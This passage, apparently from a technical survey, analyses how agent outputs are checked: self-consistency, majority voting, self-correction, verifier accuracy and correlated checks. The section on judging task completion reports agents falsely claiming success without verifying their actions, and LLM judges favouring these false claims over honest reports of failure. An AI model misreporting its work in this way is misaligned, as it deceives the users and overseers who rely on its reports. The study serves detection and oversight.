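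Taking more samples cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and always gives the right answer to another, both sets of samples have an entropy of zero, however large they are. Even a model that repeats its mistake on only 95% of runs will give five identical wrong answers in five runs 77% of the time. Runs can also agree because they share a source. If every run reads the same outdated calendar, they can all report the same incorrect free hour.

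Self-consistent errors may make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Kelly and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors recurred on the same questions. This fits the same pattern, although a model can fail a question every time with different wrong answers.

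### Consistency of tool calls

An agent's runs can also be compared by the tools it calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or adding up amounts in emails, producing 1,140 traces. The temperature was 1.0, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so all the variation came from the models.

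Yagubyan measured two kinds of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Tool sequence similarity** compares the names of the tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run lists the day's events and then creates a meeting, and another only creates the meeting, the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.
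- **Argument consistency** compares the arguments at each step. It divides the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number that appear in either. If two calls create a meeting with the same start and end times but different titles, they share two of four distinct pairs, which also gives 0.5.

The agents were more consistent in the sequence of tools they called, with an average of 0.87, than in the arguments they passed, with an average of 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered these averages to 0.79 and 0.52. Final messages almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did.

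Yagubyan then split the model-task combinations at the median similarity of their tool sequences. Runs in the more consistent half were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with correctness (the correlation was 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, because most of it concerns details such as the wording of a search or the capitalization of a name ("Alice" versus "alice").

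The gap between 90.2% and 61.2% is partly due to the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every required tool, so leaving out a tool in some runs lowered both consistency and correctness. Harder tasks may also have lowered both. Even so, consistency and correctness were only modestly correlated, at 0.32.

The result for arguments also calls for caution, because the scoring checked only key arguments, often against loose patterns. In Gurram's experiment, replacing one argument with a wrong but valid value raised the error rate by 22 points. A different search phrase may not matter, but a different date or recipient usually does. An average over all arguments hides this distinction, so a consistency check on tool calls should compare the arguments that determine the result.

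### Consistently wrong agents

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied a larger set of runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, using tools to search for and read documents. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones, depending on the model.

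Part of this gap exists because agents both behave consistently and answer correctly on easy questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship remained significant for three of the models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Consistency was least reassuring on the 36 hardest questions, which the four models answered correctly less than 40% of the time on average. In 61 cases, a model behaved consistently on one of these questions, and the grading program marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of the 52 were grading artifacts, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the stored answer was "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 actual errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases. A high error rate is expected, since Mehta defined hard questions by how often these same models failed them. But a user who saw only the consistent runs would have had no warning that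 the question was hard.

With more lenient grading, consistent runs were still right more often than inconsistent ones, by 9 to 16 points even on the hard questions. On a set of 100 questions, disagreement between runs predicted errors better than the models' own confidence ratings, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement less often, and when it did, its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. An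 agreement threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for another. Some of the agreement among samples came from a preference for options in certain positions.

### Majority voting over runs

Instead of using disagreement as a warning, a harness can run the model several times and keep the most common answer. Suppose each run has a chance p of being right, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer. With five independent runs, the right answer wins if it gets at least three votes:

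P(right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent answers has a 0.7 chance of being right, the majority has a 0.84 chance. If each has only a 0.4 chance, the majority's chance falls to 0.32, so voting makes the result worse. When wrong answers are spread over several values, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, but voting still fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

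The benefit therefore depends on the chance of success on each question, which an overall average hides. In all three cases below, a single run is right 70% of the time:

| Mix of questions | One run | Vote of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 0.7 chance of success | 70% | 84% |
| Seven in ten always succeed, three in ten always fail | 70% | 70% |
| Half always succeed, half have a 0.4 chance | 70% | 66% |

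Mehta's agents were close to the middle case. The table shows accuracy for a single run, for a vote of three runs, and for a rule under which the agent answers only if all three runs agree. The last column shows the share of questions answered under this rule. All figures are percentages.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
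| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting across three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Voting across ten runs raised it by 4.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly lowered it for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta attributes the small gains to early wrong actions, such as a poor first search, that lead many runs to the same wrong answer.

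Answering only when the runs agreed worked better for three of the models, but it withheld many right answers. With this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 18 or 19, and about 54 right ones instead of 81 or 82. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule was barely better than refusing a third of the questions at random.

On hard questions, taking a vote among a model's repeated answers can lower accuracy more often than it raises it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most losses were small and some gains were large. If a model picks the right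 option 20% of the time but picks a wrong one more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by up to 20 points. The gain can be as large as 60 points when the model picks the right option 40% of the time and every other option less often.

Agreement among answers did not identify the questions where voting helped. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common of eight answers if at least 75% agreed and otherwise voting over 64. This used about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, but accuracy was almost the same.

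These models did not use the extended reasoning that newer ones do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and took eight samples per question on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. This makes wrong answers harder to outvote. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting was likely to fail on fewer questions.

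The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on a set of competition mathematics problems, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with stronger signs of confidence, such as a higher token probability, but none of 280 comparisons showed a reliable improvement over a plain vote.

Voting is harder to apply to tool calls because correct calls can differ in form and split the vote. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples added only 0.5 points on part of BFCL, the benchmark of individual tool calls. Repeated runs can also duplicate changes to data. If a harness runs the calendar agent five times and then votes, the calendar may already contain five meetings. To avoid this, the harness has to vote on the proposed call before running it, or give each run a separate copy of the calendar.

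### Models that reject their own output

A model can also contradict itself when it checks its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something that met a stated criterion, and then to judge whether the result met it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed attributes it should have, such as being clearly marked and strategically important. When asked to evaluate this output, the model answered that the example did not have all of them.

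The tests covered 491 concepts. Because some tests are easier to pass by guessing, the researchers adjusted each agreement rate C for the rate expected by chance, c:

adjusted agreement = (C − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means the model always accepted what it had produced. The ten models averaged 0.89 when they produced one valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they listed several true examples. On a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is 50%, a score of 0.60 means a model contradicts itself one time in five.

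When the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs gave the model's most common verdict for that test. Asking the model to check the same output again would therefore usually produce the same verdict, even if that verdict was wrong.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-agreement scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made on that concept. With only ten models, the comparison cannot show that consistency causes mistakes. Some models may simply tend to answer yes when asked whether an output is valid, which would raise their agreement scores and let their mistakes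 through.

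## What a single check catches, misses and repairs

A check improves an answer only if it finds a real error and the agent then fixes it. A check can also lead the agent to change a right answer to a wrong one. The net effect depends partly on how often the agent was right before the check.

### The arithmetic of one check

Suppose an agent's first answer is right with chance a, and a check then runs. If the answer is wrong, the check detects the error with chance d, and the agent repairs a detected error with chance r. If the answer is right, the agent spoils it after the check with chance h. This usually takes a false rejection followed by a bad change, so h is normally lower than the false rejection rate. The chance that the answer is right afterwards is:

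a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)dr

The first term counts right answers that survive the check, and the second counts wrong answers that the agent detects and repairs. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives an equation of the same form. The check raises accuracy only if the repaired answers outnumber the spoiled ones, which means:

h < (1 − a)dr / a

The table applies the formula to a weak agent and a strong one. In both cases the check detects 60% of errors and the agent repairs half of those, so d = 0.6 and r = 0.5.

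| | Weak agent (a = 0.3) | Strong agent (a = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the check if h = 0 | 51.0% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy after the check if h = 1% | 50.7% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy after the check if h = 5% | 49.5% | 91.8% |
| Value of h that cancels the gain | 70% | 1.6% |

The weak agent gains about 20 points even if the check spoils one right answer in 20. The strong agent can gain at most 1.5 points because it has few errors to repair. It loses all of that gain if the check spoils more than about 1.6% of its right answers. If the agent runs the check on only some of its answers, the gain or loss shrinks in proportion.

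### Ten agents that test their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line work. Ten models each attempted all 89 tasks three times. The harness contained no instruction to check solutions.

A final score does not show whether an agent made an error and later fixed it. The researchers therefore reconstructed each run at the point where the agent first had a complete solution:

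1. Three language models read the record of the run and marked the tool call that completed the first solution the agent could have submitted, right or wrong. They did not see the official score.
2. The same three models marked whether the agent then checked the solution, and whether the first round of checks showed an error, showed no error or gave no usable result.
3. The researchers started a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's commands up to the marked call, and ran the official grader. This gave a valid result for 98% of the 2,549 runs they replayed.

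In one run, the agent had to complete a computer-checked proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected one line. The agent rewrote the line, and the new version compiled. The replay confirmed that the first proof was wrong, so the run counted as a detected error and a successful repair.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of solutions passing the agent's own check that were right.

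| Model | First solution right | Final solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 26.6 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 46.4 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9 | 38.2 | 71.5 | 25.4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8 | 47.9 | 62.8 | 36.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 56.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
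| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3 | 45.3 | 70.6 | 30.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 78.7 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 |
| Average | 31.9 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

The agents ran a check in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

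A pass was weak evidence that a solution was right, even though about 90% of right solutions passed. Most first solutions were wrong, so nearly as many wrong solutions passed as right ones. At the average rates, 100 first solutions would include about 32 right ones and 68 wrong ones, and about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones would pass. Many checks may also have been too narrow. For example, confirming that a file existed counted as a check, and it could pass whatever the file contained.

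Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, with a range of 14.6 to 36.5 points. Assuming no spoiled answers, the formula predicts a gain of 20.6 points from the average rates, or 18.5 points when applied to each model before averaging. The two predictions differ because averages over models do not multiply exactly. The gap of about 7 points between the per-model prediction and the measured gain probably comes mostly from later checks, because the detection rate covers only the first round while final accuracy reflects the whole run. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula predicts a gain of 19.7 points, but the measured gain was 36.5.

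Checking may not account for all of the 25.4 points. They include any improvement an agent made after its first complete solution, and the study had no comparison group of agents that stopped there. The labels also contain some errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labeling models agreed with the human labels 77% to 87% of the time.

The four strongest agents detected 49% to 58% of their errors, while the six Qwen models detected 63% to 72%. But the strongest agents repaired 68% to 76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24% to 55% for the Qwen models. Across the ten models, repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. This is expected, since a model that can solve a task is also better placed to fix a failed attempt at it.

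### Training a model to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also trained three of the Qwen models to check solutions better. A common way to train a smaller model is to have it imitate complete runs by a stronger one. This trains the smaller model to check the stronger model's solutions, but in use it has to check its own, which contain different mistakes.

Their alternative, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, combines the two models in one run. The smaller model works until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers kept only the successful runs, deleted the instruction, and trained the smaller model to imitate only the stronger model's part. They trained each model on about 7,500 runs.

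The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, tests whether the training carries over to different work.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitating complete runs | Imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
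| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method did better in all six comparisons, with both methods using the same tasks and number of examples. Imitating complete runs made all three models worse on SWE-bench.

Better checking explains only part of the improvement. After training, the models' first solutions were right 5.5 percentage points more often on average, and the average gain after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. Fewer than 2% of the trained models' runs went from a right solution to a wrong one.

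On tasks that all versions could solve, the trained models wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but needed fewer exchanges with the terminal. As a result, they processed slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total than before training.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

The terminal agents could run programs, so their checks produced new evidence. In a simpler kind of check, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model is prompted to reread its answer and correct any mistakes, with no new evidence to draw on.

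Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review available. For comparison, they also ran a version that used the answer key to stop as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

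| Model and task | First answer | After one review | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |

GPT-4's mathematics result is a real example of the strong agent in the formula. Its accuracy fell by 4 points after one review, so the review must have changed at least 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers. A second review lowered accuracy further, to 89.0%.

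The answer key removed this risk by preventing the model from changing right answers, so h is 0. It also identified every wrong answer, so d is 1. Earlier studies using such keys reported large gains from self-correction, but a user who already had the right answer would not need the model.

GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushed it to switch answers.

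Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study, self-correction raised the score on a writing task with constraints from 44.0 to 67.0, but the review instructions included task details that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added those details to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

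Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that ordinary models could correct themselves on general tasks just by being asked. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can split an answer into parts and check each one. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been trained on large numbers of examples. They concluded that the main difficulty was producing good feedback, not using it.

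They also describe a common flaw in experiments, which is letting a model search the web only while correcting its answer. The comparison is unfair because the model could have searched before answering. Similarly, an agent whose check adds a search should be compared with one that searches from the start.

Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models at temperature 0 on logic problems, reasoning puzzles, expert questions and word games. Averaged over the models, self-correction improved the results on every benchmark. Their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, also give h and the product dr:

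| Task and model | Accuracy before (%) | Right answers spoiled, h (%) | Wrong answers corrected, dr (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 0 | 74 | 93.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 38 | 20 | 34.5 |
| Reasoning puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 3.5 | 25 | 85.1 |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 27 | 16 | 35.4 |

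The logic problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A proposed answer is easy to check, even though finding one can be hard, because the model only has to go through the formula one part at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on these problems. On the multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, and these new errors slightly outnumbered its corrections.

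Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled far fewer right answers on the same puzzles, but it also had fewer errors to repair. Its gain of 1.1 points was too small to distinguish from chance, and would have disappeared if the model had spoiled 4.8% of its right answers instead of 3.5%.

Across about 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, those with answers that were easier to check tended to benefit more, with a correlation of 0.65. Two language models rated how easy the answers were to check, so the ratings are approximate. Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the extra computation for a majority vote would have worked better.

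### Why models overlook errors in their own output

A model may miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it does not use that knowledge on its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the error was part of the model's own unfinished answer, and the model continued from there. In the other, it was part of the user's message. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right final answer:

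relative drop = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 55.6% of cases when the error was the user's and 36.3% when it was the model's own, a relative drop of 35%. The average drop across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. The drop appeared even with trivial mistakes, such as an answer that was off by one.

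The 64.5% figure measures only how much an error's location matters, not the share of their own errors that models miss. Tsui planted most of the errors, but also tested some that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the drop by an average of 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show a writer noticing a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples containing corrections reduced its drop by 76%.

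Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, showed little or no drop. Some did slightly better when the error was in their own text. With errors planted in its own answer, Qwen3-32B reached the right result 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect in agents. They put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's own reasoning and asked it to review its work. They then repeated the same step in a user message, a tool return or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions raised the rate of open rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems.

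The change did not make the final answers more accurate. The agents had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Pointing out the wrong step still matters if another agent or a person will reuse the reasoning, but a developer who counts only the errors an agent points out could overestimate the benefit.

### Stronger agents make errors that are harder to detect

The detection rate depends on the agent as well as the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The verifiers had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting each solution.

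Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models' solutions often contained visible faults, such as contradictions, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the result looked sound.

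This reduces the strong agent's possible gain in the formula. With a = 0.95 and r = 0.5, lowering the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.17 cuts the largest possible gain from 1.5 points to 0.4, and making just 0.45% of the right answers wrong cancels it.

GPT-4o, the stronger verifier, judged weak models' solutions better than the small Qwen2.5-7B did, but the two gave similarly small gains on solutions from strong models. The verifiers and most of the solvers are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. But the terminal agents show the same tendency, since the strongest four detected the smallest share of their own errors.

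*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. In the terminal study, by contrast, stronger agents repaired more of the errors they detected, possibly because they received compiler messages and test results, which can show where an error is.

False rejections have a different cause. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognized right solutions less often on hard problems, whichever model wrote the solutions. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a right one. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard group. A verifier that cannot solve hard tasks may therefore lead an agent to discard right answers where the agent most needs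 help.

### Judging whether a task was completed

Many developers have a language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well such judges detect false success, where the agent claims to have done something that the database shows it did not do.

The main data were 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often gave reasons why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

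Five judges scored about 300 of the runs under several sets of instructions. Advani used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, when it could not see the agent's final message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent never saw.

The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Their AUROC for telling false claims of success from honest reports of failure was only 0.18 to 0.30, which is worse than guessing (0.5). They tended to rate agents that wrongly claimed success above agents that admitted failure, so a developer who used these scores to choose between agents would favor the dishonest reports.

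The problem also occurred without any closing message. In the AppWorld benchmark, agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. They report success or failure in a database field, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls. The best AUROC was 0.54, even though one set of instructions explained that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

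Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on both benchmarks. Advani trained them on runs with known outcomes, using the words in customer-service runs and the names of the calls in AppWorld runs. On unseen tasks, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld. If people could review only the most suspicious 10% of the customer-service runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking, compared with 13% using the best judge's. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run.

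Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so an agent that automatically retried every flagged task would often redo completed work. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each outcome from the new setting, the AUROC recovered to about 0.8.

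Advani recommends using the classifier only to decide which runs people should review. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the check should compare the agent's claims with the state of the system, for example by checking whether the refund is in the database.

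## What further checks add when their errors are correlated

A developer who does not trust a single check can run several and deliver an answer only if all of them accept it. If the checks make unrelated mistakes, each one removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, and a handful can make wrong answers rare. If they tend to miss the same errors, the first check catches most of the errors that the whole set would catch. Further checks can also do harm, since each may reject some right answers.

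The calculations here cover checks that only accept or reject an answer. The agent does not repair a rejected answer, though the harness may discard it and try again.

### Independent checks

Suppose an answer is right with chance p before any check. A check accepts a right answer with chance β and a wrong one with chance α. Out of all answers, a share pβ is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α is wrong and accepted. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the ratio of these two shares:

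odds after one check = p / (1 − p) × β / α

The check multiplies the original odds by β/α. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, extends this to k checks with the same rates. If the mistakes of one check are unrelated to the mistakes of the others, each check multiplies the odds by the same factor:

odds after k checks = p / (1 − p) × (β / α)^k

Each check adds the same amount, log(β/α), to the log-odds, so the error rate among accepted answers falls exponentially with the number of checks. The idea goes back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote of independent, better-than-chance jurors becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and to von Neumann, who studied in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

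Aksu's example has p = 0.55, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, so each check multiplies the odds by 4:

| Checks | Wrong answers among those accepted | Right answers that pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 33% |

Five checks reduce the error rate from 45% to less than 0.1%, but they also reject two thirds of the right answers. *Maestro Order* (2026), a companion paper, reproduces these laws in simulations and lists correlated errors among the ways a real system can fail.

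### Why later checks catch less

Repeated checks don't make independent mistakes when some errors are more convincing than others. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers contain crude errors, which a check accepts 10% of the time, and the other 50 contain subtle errors, which it accepts 50% of the time. The first check accepts 5 answers with crude errors and 25 with subtle ones, or 30% of the total. A second check of the same kind accepts 13 of those 30, or 43%, because most of them contain subtle errors. If its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would again accept 30%, or 9 answers.

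Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives a formula for any mix of errors. It takes three steps:

1. Each error has its own false acceptance rate α. Given that rate, the verdicts of different checks are independent, so the error passes k checks with chance α^k.
2. Averaged over all errors, the chance of passing k checks is m_k, the mean of α^k. Statisticians call this the k-th moment of α.
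3. Suppose for now that right answers always pass. Then a share p of all answers is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)m_k is wrong and accepted.

The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore:

reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)m_k)

If every error has the same α, m_k equals α^k and the formula reduces to Aksu's. If α varies, m_k is larger than the average α raised to the power k for any k above 1, so assuming independence underestimates the remaining errors.

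A single number describes how much α varies. It is the correlation between two verdicts on the same error:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch. It is 1 if checks always accept some errors and always reject the rest, in which case a second check adds nothing.

Han works through a case with p = 0.5, an average false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution with parameters a = 0.7 and b = 1.63, so an error that has already passed j checks has a chance of (a + j) / (a + b + j) of passing the next one. The first five checks accept 30%, 51%, 62%, 69% and 74% of the errors that reach them. Multiplying these rates gives m₅ = 0.049, and the reliability after five checks is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049) = 0.953.

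| Checks | Errors the latest check accepts | Wrong answers among those accepted | The same if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |

After five checks, the error rate is 4.7%, about 20 times the 0.24% that independence predicts. Going from five checks to ten cuts the error rate by a factor of only 2.6, compared with about 400 if the checks were independent. When the number of checks, k, is large, the error rate in Han's model falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 1.63, doubling the number of checks then reduces the error rate to about a third of its previous value.

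### Errors that no check catches

In the table, every error would fail some check eventually. If the checks share a blind spot, some errors pass however many checks the harness runs. Let c be the share of errors that every check accepts. Then m_k can never fall below c, and the reliability has a ceiling:

highest possible reliability = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

If 10% of errors get past every check and half the agent's answers are right to begin with, at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, of the answers that pass can be right. The limit is 98.9% for an agent that starts out right 90% of the time, and 81% for one that starts out right 30% of the time.

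Because of the ceiling, a series of checks can multiply the odds by at most 1/c, which is a factor of 10 when c = 0.1. Two of the independent checks in Aksu's example multiply the odds by 16, which is more than any number of checks that share this blind spot could.

### How more checks can make results worse

Real checks also reject some right answers, such as correct code in an unusual style. Han therefore lets the chance of accepting a right answer vary from one answer to the next, just as α varies between errors. If n_k is the average chance that a right answer passes k checks, then:

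reliability = p × n_k / (p × n_k + (1 − p)m_k)

In Han's example, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and p is again 0.5. The table shows what happens as checks accumulate:

| Checks | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are right | The same if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
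| 3 | 33% | 9.5% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | almost 100% |

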